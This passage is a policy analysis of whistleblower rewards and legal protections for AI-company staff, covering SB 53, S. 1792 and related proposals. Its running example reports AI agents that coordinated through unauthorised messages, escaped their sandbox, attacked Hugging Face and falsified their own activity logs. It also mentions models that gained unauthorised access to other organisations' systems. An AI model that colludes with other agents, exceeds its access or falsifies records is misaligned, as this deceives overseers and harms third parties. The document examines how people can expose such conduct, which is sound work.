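A larger study started with frauds instead of whistleblowers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 percent, auditors for 10 percent and the SEC for 7 percent.

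Healthcare offered a natural comparison because companies there often bill the government, and the False Claims Act, a federal law, lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds but only 14 percent of those in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, and neither group includes undiscovered frauds. Still, the gap is large and in the direction one would expect if rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

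The same study found that 82 percent of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had lost important responsibilities. That is worse than the figure in Beri and Baker's sample, though both figures cover only people the public could identify.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested deterrence more directly in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). They compared companies for which the SEC's rewards were new with companies that had already faced paid whistleblowers under state laws that reward reports of fraud against public funds. They estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12 to 22 percent. The estimate assumes that fraud would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups, which is hard to be sure of in the years after a financial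 crisis.

Reducing the financial harm from retaliation seems to help as well. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more complaints to the federal workplace safety regulator where states increased unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful. An AI researcher's pay is far above any unemployment benefit, so the comparable measure would be legal help or compensation for lost equity.

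A legal ban on retaliation may be much weaker in practice than it looks. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, even if they tell only their managers, and it shifts the burden of proof to the employer. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly studied the Act's first three years and found that employees won 3.6 percent of the cases that government investigators decided and 6.5 percent of those that went on to an administrative judge.

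Low success rates don't prove that the decisions were wrong, because some complaints are weak and employers may settle the strong ones. But Moberly found that officials had read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof to employees' disadvantage. An engineer deciding whether to speak would be unwise to rely on such a law for protection. Rewards partly make up for this weakness, because a whistleblower can receive one without proving why she was dismissed.

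### Awards need a penalty, and penalties need a rule

If the engineer who saw AI agents communicating in June 2026 had sent a tip to the SEC, she would almost certainly have received no award. The SEC pays whistleblowers up to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and there would have been no penalty because no securities rule forbids agents from leaving each other notes.

She would have had a better case if OpenAI had told investors that its agents worked in isolation when it knew they did not. Securities law forbids even private companies from lying to investors. As AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public, more of what they say about safety will appear in documents for investors. Anthropic's amended filing in November, for instance, discussed its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

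Rewards could work now for some other AI matters. Beri and Baker suggest using them to catch people who smuggle advanced AI chips into China in breach of American export controls. Smuggling is much more like financial fraud than a worrying test result is, because a smuggler breaks a definite rule, leaves shipping records and can be fined.

New rules could extend this approach. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers of the largest AI models to get a regulator's approval before training a model and again before deploying it, as aircraft makers need certificates for new types of plane. It lists unsanctioned internal deployment as a major problem for such a system and recommends stronger whistleblower protection. If the approval for a training run required the company to keep its agents isolated, the engineer's observation would be evidence of a violation and could lead to an award.

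The penalties would also have to be large. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. For a 30 percent award to replace $2 million, the government would have to collect about $6.7 million. If the tip had only a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the penalty would have to be about $33 million for the expected award to equal $2 million, even ignoring future salary.

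Beri and Baker therefore recommend that penalties rise with what a company gains by breaking the law, and that AI whistleblowers get more than 30 percent of the penalty unless it is very high. The award should stay below the full penalty, because otherwise an employee and a company could arrange a violation and split the profit. They also warn that introducing very high rewards all at once might make companies resist audits and other regulation.

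A government could instead pay for information about dangers that don't involve breaking the law. For example, it could give a fixed sum when independent experts confirm that a report revealed a serious and previously unknown risk. That would cover the engineer. But there would be no penalty to finance the award, so taxpayers would have to fund it. The experts would also have to agree on what counts as serious, which is much harder than verifying a court order to pay $20 million.

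### False tips and mixed motives

Rewards might attract false reports. The SEC receives plenty of useless reports, but it pays only after a successful case, and a deliberate lie on the form is perjury. It can also permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal year 2025.

Beri and Baker argue that the harm from false tips depends on how often they succeed, not on how many arrive. If regulators often punished innocent companies, obeying the law would do little to protect a company, so it would have less reason to obey. A false tip that an official reads and discards takes up only some of that official's time. This argument is weaker for urgent tips about AI, because a regulator might halt an important training run as a precaution before finding out that the report was mistaken, and a competitor could profit from the delay.

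Rewards might also tempt people to wait, because an employee who gets a percentage of the penalty earns more if the violation continues for another year. To discourage this, the SEC cuts awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal year 2025. It reduced four others because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. The deductions for delay can't remove the temptation entirely, since an employee can often truthfully say that she needed time to be sure.

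Some psychologists and economists fear that payment can "crowd out" conscience, making people who would have reported a danger because it was right less willing to do so once reporting looks like a way to get rich. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), which used a survey experiment with more than 2,000 employees, found that rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already considered the misconduct morally offensive. A 2023 review by Wallmeier, which Beri and Baker cite, found that rewards generally make people more willing to report, but that experiments have produced mixed results on crowding out.

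This matters for AI safety staff, many of whom took their jobs because they worry about the technology. A company could also portray a whistleblower who stands to gain millions as a bounty hunter. But an employee can refuse an award or give it away, and even those who report for moral reasons need money to live on if they are dismissed. On the present evidence, rewards seem likely to produce more reports than they discourage, especially if the government presents them as compensation for what whistleblowers lose.

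### Who would read the tips

Tips achieve little if the SEC lacks the staff to review them. Orrick reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal year 2025, nearly 19 percent more than the year before. Beri and Baker relay criticism that a team of only 30 to 50 people sifts tens of thousands of whistleblower tips a year. If a team of that size read all 27,000 whistleblower tips from fiscal year 2025, each member would have to handle two to four every working day.

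This weakens deterrence as well. In the example of 50 employees with a 2 percent chance each of reporting, if officials act on only half of the reports, each employee effectively has a 1 percent chance of exposing the danger. The overall chance of exposure then drops from 64 percent to 39 percent, where it was before the reward. Employees may also notice that officials ignore reports. In at least 40 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on a report.

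An agency may be shorter of the expertise to assess tips than of the time. Markopolos sent the SEC detailed warnings about Madoff for years before the fraud collapsed in 2008. The SEC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had received enough information to uncover the fraud, but that inexperienced staff had failed to investigate properly. This happened at an agency that was supposed to understand investment funds. A new AI office might have to judge whether a hundred pages of agents' messages show dangerous coordination or a harmless quirk of training, and it would compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

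Whistleblowers can supply some of the missing expertise. The whistleblower who helped the SEC prepare its subpoenas told investigators what to ask for and whom to ask. Outsiders to an AI company lack that knowledge. The office could also call in independent evaluators, provided they had no ties to the company under investigation.

Even a well-staffed AI office would have to work much faster than the SEC usually does. A securities case that takes four years can still recover investors' money, but at OpenAI two weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. The office would therefore need technical staff who could read an urgent tip the same day and the legal power to demand the company's logs that week.

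## California's frontier AI law, SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The Act requires developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. It also protects some employees who warn of a catastrophe, even when nobody has broken a law. The state has taken reports under the Act since January 2026, but it gave the officials who read them no new power to demand a company's logs.

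### What developers must publish and report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes its strictest duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

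LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. Others may have qualified since. Companies often don't disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't easily tell which developers the Act covers.

The main duties are these:

- A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
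- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The default is every three months, but the company may choose another reasonable schedule.
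- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

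1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception are exempt.

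Only the last of these can happen before anyone has been harmed. A large developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for being classed as large. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

### The whistleblower rules

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI, a court could read this definition broadly or narrowly. A broad reading would arguably cover everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. On a narrow reading, only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks would qualify. Contractors are excluded either way, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous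 behaviour. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

The Act protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act's transparency rules or that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety through a catastrophic risk.

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the Act for not specifying whether it means California's Attorney General or the federal one. This hardly matters, since the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. It is less clear whether a member of Congress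 counts as one, which would matter to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to answer Senator Blumenthal's questions. The Act does not expressly protect disclosures to journalists, the public or an independent evaluator, even in an emergency.

A developer may not adopt or enforce a contract or policy that prevents covered employees from making these disclosures. It also may not sign a contract that stops them from reporting violations of other laws. A confidentiality agreement therefore cannot stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, although it can still stop her from telling the outside evaluator METR.

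The company must also inform covered employees of their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. An employee who gets the annual letter has good evidence that her employer considers her covered, much better evidence than a workplace notice would give her.

Large developers must run an internal channel that covered employees can use to report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the employee has accused. These requirements go beyond what OpenAI's policy promises for safety concerns.

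LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the Act if the company identified and punished her.

An employee who qualifies can sue, and the Act shifts the burden of proof to the company, on the stricter "clear and convincing" standard. While the case is pending, she can ask for an order against the company, and she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend it. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

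Luskin objects that the Act doesn't mention damages or back pay and lets companies require private arbitration. But LawAI thinks a whistleblower who won a lawsuit would be entitled to damages. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a large developer.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

If nobody has broken a law, a covered employee's protection depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The Act defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

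- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and the Act excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities.

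A test of substantial and specific danger, like the one for federal employees, sets no minimum number of victims. SB 53 uses almost the same words but also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk.

The definition's threshold concerns the size of the harm, not its probability. If a model is almost certain to escape its operators' control and seriously injure 40 people, that danger falls outside the definition. A 1 percent chance that a model will escape and kill 10,000 people falls inside it if a court accepts that a 1 percent risk is "material". The Act is therefore better suited to warnings about unlikely disasters than to warnings about likely but smaller accidents.

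LawAI notes other gaps. If a model harms hundreds of people at different times and in different ways, each incident may be too small to count. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count either, however much damage it does.

The threshold also requires an estimate that AI staff can seldom make. An engineer may have good reason to think a model is deceiving its monitors but be unable to say whether the result would be 5 casualties or 500. She needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger is large enough, but she has to predict whether a judge will agree that she had it.

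### How the protection narrowed

In 2024, California came close to passing a broader law, SB 1047, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees, and required annual outside audits. Newsom vetoed it and commissioned the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025.

The expert report discussed protecting contractors and third parties too, because wider coverage could have "stronger accountability benefits". San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how the bill changed, calls this a recommendation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative praised the experts for supporting people who report in good faith on risks that don't involve breaking the law, but thought their other proposals were close to existing American practice and fell short of international standards.

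Early drafts of SB 53 extended whistleblower protections to employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped independent audits, limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee met on 11 September and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

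One change had the opposite effect from the others. The threshold was more than 100 deaths in an earlier version analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

It is not clear who asked for the amendments on whistleblowers. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about bad publicity and leaks of proprietary information.

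### Is the protection an illusion?

San Francisco Public Press concluded that the Act "creates a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections". The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, had backed an early draft but found the later, narrower definition of a whistleblower "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage.

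These critics are right about who qualifies, but San Francisco Public Press overstates its case when it says that employees are mostly protected only after harm has occurred. An employee's disclosure has to be about a danger, which can lie entirely in the future. Most critical safety incidents do require harm to have occurred, but they determine what the company must report and which jobs are covered. Rosenberg's crystal ball remark also overstates the difficulty, because employees need only reasonable cause, which is much less than proof.

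Gandhi defended the restrictions as a balance, arguing that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. But the Act already protects trade secrets by limiting who may receive a report. It also exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Gandhi's argument is therefore a better reason for excluding journalists than for excluding contractors, since a contractor who tells the Attorney General about a dangerous model reveals no more to competitors than an employee who does the same.

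Wiener called it "a very bold new step" to protect warnings about practices that may be legal. San Francisco Public Press points out that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways have long done this, for contractors as well as employees, and without requiring that the danger be catastrophic. The step still matters in California because the state's general whistleblower law does not cover dangerous practices that are legal.

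Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think the law's protections are inadequate as written but that the state could greatly improve them through how it interprets the law. For instance, the Attorney General could publish a broad reading of "covered employee". Courts would not have to follow that reading, but an engineer could show it to her lawyer.

### California's general law and New York's

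Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. They may report to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate. SB 53 leaves these rights intact, including for employees who are not "covered".

SB 53 is more useful to whistleblowers than its own whistleblower rules suggest, because its transparency rules create new violations to report. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework, and any employee can report it. The same applies if the company misleads the public about catastrophic risk or conceals a critical safety incident. LawAI considers this the Act's major success. How much it helps depends on what the company has promised, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

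SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's hotline. According to the Assembly committee's summary of existing law, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, so LawAI's claim that the state's channels have no confidentiality requirement is not quite right.

New York's general law also covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the employer has broken a law. According to LawAI, it extends to contractors and can apply even when only one person faces significant harm. When New York passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, it relied on this existing protection for AI staff. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states.

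### What the engineer could report

The engineer at OpenAI works in San Francisco, so California law applies to her. Whether it would have protected her in June 2026 depends on her job, the harm she expected from the agents' unauthorised messages, and whom she told.

| Her job | What she has good grounds to believe | Whom she tells | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents for security threats | The agents could escape control and seriously injure more than 50 people in one attack | The Attorney General or her manager | Yes |
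| Monitoring AI agents for security threats | The same | METR or a journalist | No |
| Monitoring AI agents for security threats | The agents could break into another company and do $20 million of damage | The Attorney General | No, unless she also has grounds to suspect a violation of law |
| Designing features for ChatGPT | The agents could escape control and seriously injure more than 50 people in one attack | The Attorney General | Probably not |
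| Designing features for ChatGPT | OpenAI is not following its published safety framework | The Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services or her manager | Yes, under the general law |
| Testing models as an outside contractor | Any of these | The Attorney General | Probably not |

The third row closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been hurt and nothing public suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. A security engineer who had predicted the attack exactly and warned the Attorney General two weeks earlier would not have met the catastrophic test with that prediction alone. She would also have had to argue that agents capable of the attack could do something far worse, such as disabling hospital computers. That argument might well have been reasonable, but her protection would have depended on the more speculative part of her warning.

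As described, the engineer is in a weak position because she has no known safety role, expects no particular number of casualties and knows of no violation. Her best chance would be to read OpenAI's framework before reporting anything. If it promised to keep agents isolated from each other during testing, messages between them would be evidence that OpenAI was breaking the law, and she could report the messages whatever her job.

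In New York she would not need a safety role or an estimate of casualties, but she would still have to explain what the agents might do and to whom, because general unease about agents talking to each other may not count as "specific".

### The first year

The attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of the Act's incident rules, and OpenAI did not have to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Mission Local also reports that the Act did not cover the takeover of the German wiki or the cases in which models at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

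The attack didn't kill or injure anyone, so only the rule about deception could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that the Act excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exemption is for tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, which showed that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This looks like deceiving the developer, but whether it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" is debatable, and under the Act OpenAI makes that judgement first.

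California has not yet published figures for the law's first year. Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts confidential incident reports from companies and the public, and risk summaries from companies, but gives no totals. The first annual reports, one on incidents and one on employees' disclosures, are due from 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether any employee has used the new protections.

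Legislators don't seem to know much more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Attorney General has announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack, but does not appear to have announced a penalty under the Act.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the Act as a way of gathering evidence for later rules. The Act leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. The study calls the Act a critical first step, but concludes that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the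 Office of Emergency Services, so the study is well informed but not entirely an outside view.

Verification is the Act's weakest part. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. CalMatters (2025) reported shortly before the Act took effect that only three of 13 companies in a study by Bommasani's group regularly reported incidents, so voluntary disclosure was unlikely to make up for the lack of verification.

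Even a protected warning may achieve little. LawAI observes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law. SB 53's new protection most benefits employees who report dangers that are still legal, but those are the reports the Attorney General is least able to act on.

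The attack has increased political support for regulation. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the Act, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November Newsom released recommendations for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also mentions two newly signed laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and the other a state register of AI auditors. Wider incident reporting would help employees indirectly, by giving them more violations to report. The main recommendations do not include extending whistleblower protection to contractors or lowering the catastrophic threshold.

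## The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would forbid employers to punish employees or contractors for reporting certain problems to managers or the government. It would cover warnings about dangers much smaller than a catastrophe, but would not set safety rules for AI companies.

### What staff could report, and to whom

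One of the two kinds of problem the bill covers is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. An engineer who finds that any contractor can download a new model's weights could report this without showing that anyone had taken them or that harm would follow.

An "AI violation" means either of these:

- a breach of federal law that is related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or that someone commits in the course of it;
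- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The whistleblower needs only to reasonably believe that one of these has happened. She may tell the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she may tell her supervisor or a colleague who she reasonably believes has the authority to deal with the problem. The bill also protects people who testify in or assist an official investigation.

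The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. The employer can be almost any business that pays them, and the bill's definition of AI includes most software that learns from data. A nurse could therefore use the law to report a hospital's dangerous diagnostic system. The Senate text excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

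### Dangers that break no rule

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example of why the second kind of AI violation matters. In this example, a company learns from its own tests that users could get its new model to carry out cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to defeat, and misrepresents the test results in public. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find that the company had broken some broad criminal law, but beforehand it is highly uncertain whether it has broken any. An employee who reported this to a government agency in confidence could lose her job and have no legal claim.

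SB 53 has since made some false statements about AI risk illegal in California, but only when the risk is catastrophic. An attack costing tens of millions of dollars may fall well below that threshold.

For decades, the law has protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger". One of the main cases began in 2003, when Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway near the capital, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The government dismissed her in July 2004. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court told judges to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. In 2010 the court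 held that the law protected her warning about the parkway, and she won reinstatement in January 2011.

The case supports Sayidali and colleagues' view that the standard does not require a catastrophe. But AI experts disagree most about likelihood and timing. A test showing that a model can already disable a hospital's network would probably meet the standard, while a memo arguing that AI might escape human control within ten years probably would not. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill to leave highly speculative fears unprotected.

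The bill also sets a condition that federal employees do not face: the company must have failed to respond appropriately to the danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete this condition. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, that nobody knows what "appropriately" means, and that a company could point to any cosmetic measure as its response.

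The reasonable belief standard makes this less severe than they suggest, since she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. The condition causes a different problem for the first person to notice a danger. If her managers don't know about it yet, they have not failed to respond, so on a literal reading the bill would not protect her for telling them. A court might avoid that perverse result, but Congress could prevent it by deleting a few words.

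### From the complaint to a jury

A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under the procedure of an aviation safety law. Once she showed that her report contributed to the retaliation, the burden of proof would shift to her employer, on the same "clear and convincing" standard as in SB 53. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* calls access to federal court critical because cases often drag on at government agencies.

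Whistleblowers could miss a deadline under the bill without realizing it. The bill allows several years to file a lawsuit, but a whistleblower must first complain to the Department of Labor. It sets no separate deadline for that complaint, and the aviation whistleblower law whose procedures it adopts allows only 90 days. Someone dismissed on 1 August would therefore probably have to complain by 30 October.

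A successful whistleblower would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Workers could not sign away these rights in a contract, and employers could not require private arbitration first.

Employees may still find it difficult to win. They rarely won in the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the same Labor Department procedure. The department can order reinstatement before a final decision, but only if it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated.

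### The engineer under the federal bill

Unlike California's SB 53, the bill would protect the engineer at OpenAI regardless of her role, and it would not require her to predict more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. She could also write to any member of Congress, but it is unclear whether SB 53 lets her do that.

She would still have to describe a specific danger. A judge who followed the *Chambers* case would ask what harm the agents could do together, how likely it was and how soon it could happen. She would do better to write that agents trained to find security flaws are exchanging methods and could break into another company within weeks. That prediction would have been accurate, and the bill would probably cover it even if she expected only $20 million of damage.

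Her colleagues' advice that the tests could continue would help her case, because she could reasonably call it an inadequate response. OpenAI would reply that people who understood the tests had considered the matter. Her case would be stronger after 27 June, when on-call staff had identified the message board and still saw no need to stop the test, than on the day she first noticed the messages.

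If she had reason to think the agents could move a model's weights outside the company, she could instead report a security vulnerability, and would not have to show a serious danger or a poor response. But she has seen only messages on an internal service, so her argument that there is a vulnerability would be weak.

### Why the bill has stalled

Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives.

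Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, and noted the lack of substantial industry opposition. A year later, despite bipartisan support, it was still in committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no hearings or other activity.

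In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists their amendment, number 6115, among more than 200 that day. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning it was available for debate but had not yet come up for a vote.

Congress was still working on the defence bill at the start of December 2026, and neither the amendment nor S. 1792 appears to have become law. If both chambers don't pass S. 1792 before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

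### Other federal proposals

In June 2026, Obernolte also published a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. Its whistleblower rule looks narrower than the one in S. 1792. According to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would protect employees and contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law", with much the same remedies. The summary does not mention dangers that break no law.

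The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would turn leading state laws against retaliation into nationwide standards. Judging by the summary's wording, it would fall short of those laws, because California and New York both protect some warnings about dangers that break no law. The draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development for three years. If that includes SB 53's whistleblower rules, a safety engineer in San Francisco could have less protection than she has now. New York's whistleblower law should stay in force because it applies to every industry.

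Three other proposals would regulate frontier AI without overriding stronger state laws. It is not clear whether they contain whistleblower protections.

| Proposal | Whistleblower protection | What it would require or create |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 and the defence bill amendment | Reports of security lapses, breaches of federal law and badly handled dangers | No safety duties |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Reports of breaches of federal AI law | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits |
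| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | A federal regulator and evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Unclear | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

These proposals would still affect whistleblowers if Congress also passed S. 1792, because each new federal duty would add to the violations staff could report. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, regrets that S. 1792 does not cover companies that ignore their own safety procedures. The Great American AI Act would largely solve this by making large developers follow their published frameworks. If the SAFE AI Act put government evaluators inside OpenAI, the engineer could make a protected report to a regulator on site.

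A change to the FRONTIER Act might help her too. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containment after the attack on Hugging Face. If the final text required companies to keep agents isolated during tests, she would have a violation to report.

### Three gaps

Sayidali and colleagues support S. 1792, but in August 2026 they named three gaps in it and the related proposals.

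The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help people only after they have spoken up. OpenAI could hand out its 2024 exit agreement again without breaking the proposed law, although it could not enforce the agreement against someone who made a protected report. Employees who don't know that the agreement would be unenforceable against them if they made such a report may stay silent. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 government audit that found sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable. Rule 21F-17 already bans such agreements where they impede reports to the SEC, which obtained an $18 million penalty in one case in fiscal year 2024. Gitau and colleagues have drafted a similar ban for AI.

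The bill also leaves out people the company does not pay, such as METR's team at Anthropic. If they reported something alarming to a regulator, Anthropic could end their access without breaking the law. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. That would protect METR's team, but not a researcher who tests a public chatbot without an invitation.

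The last gap is that the bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. An engineer who lost a year's pay would get about $1.1 million if a court doubled all of it. If the court left out the equity, she would get between $480,000 and $620,000, roughly the year's pay she lost. A court might award the equity as ordinary damages, but the case law is unsettled, and shares in a private company are hard to value. Sayidali and colleagues think adding one sentence to the bill could settle the matter.

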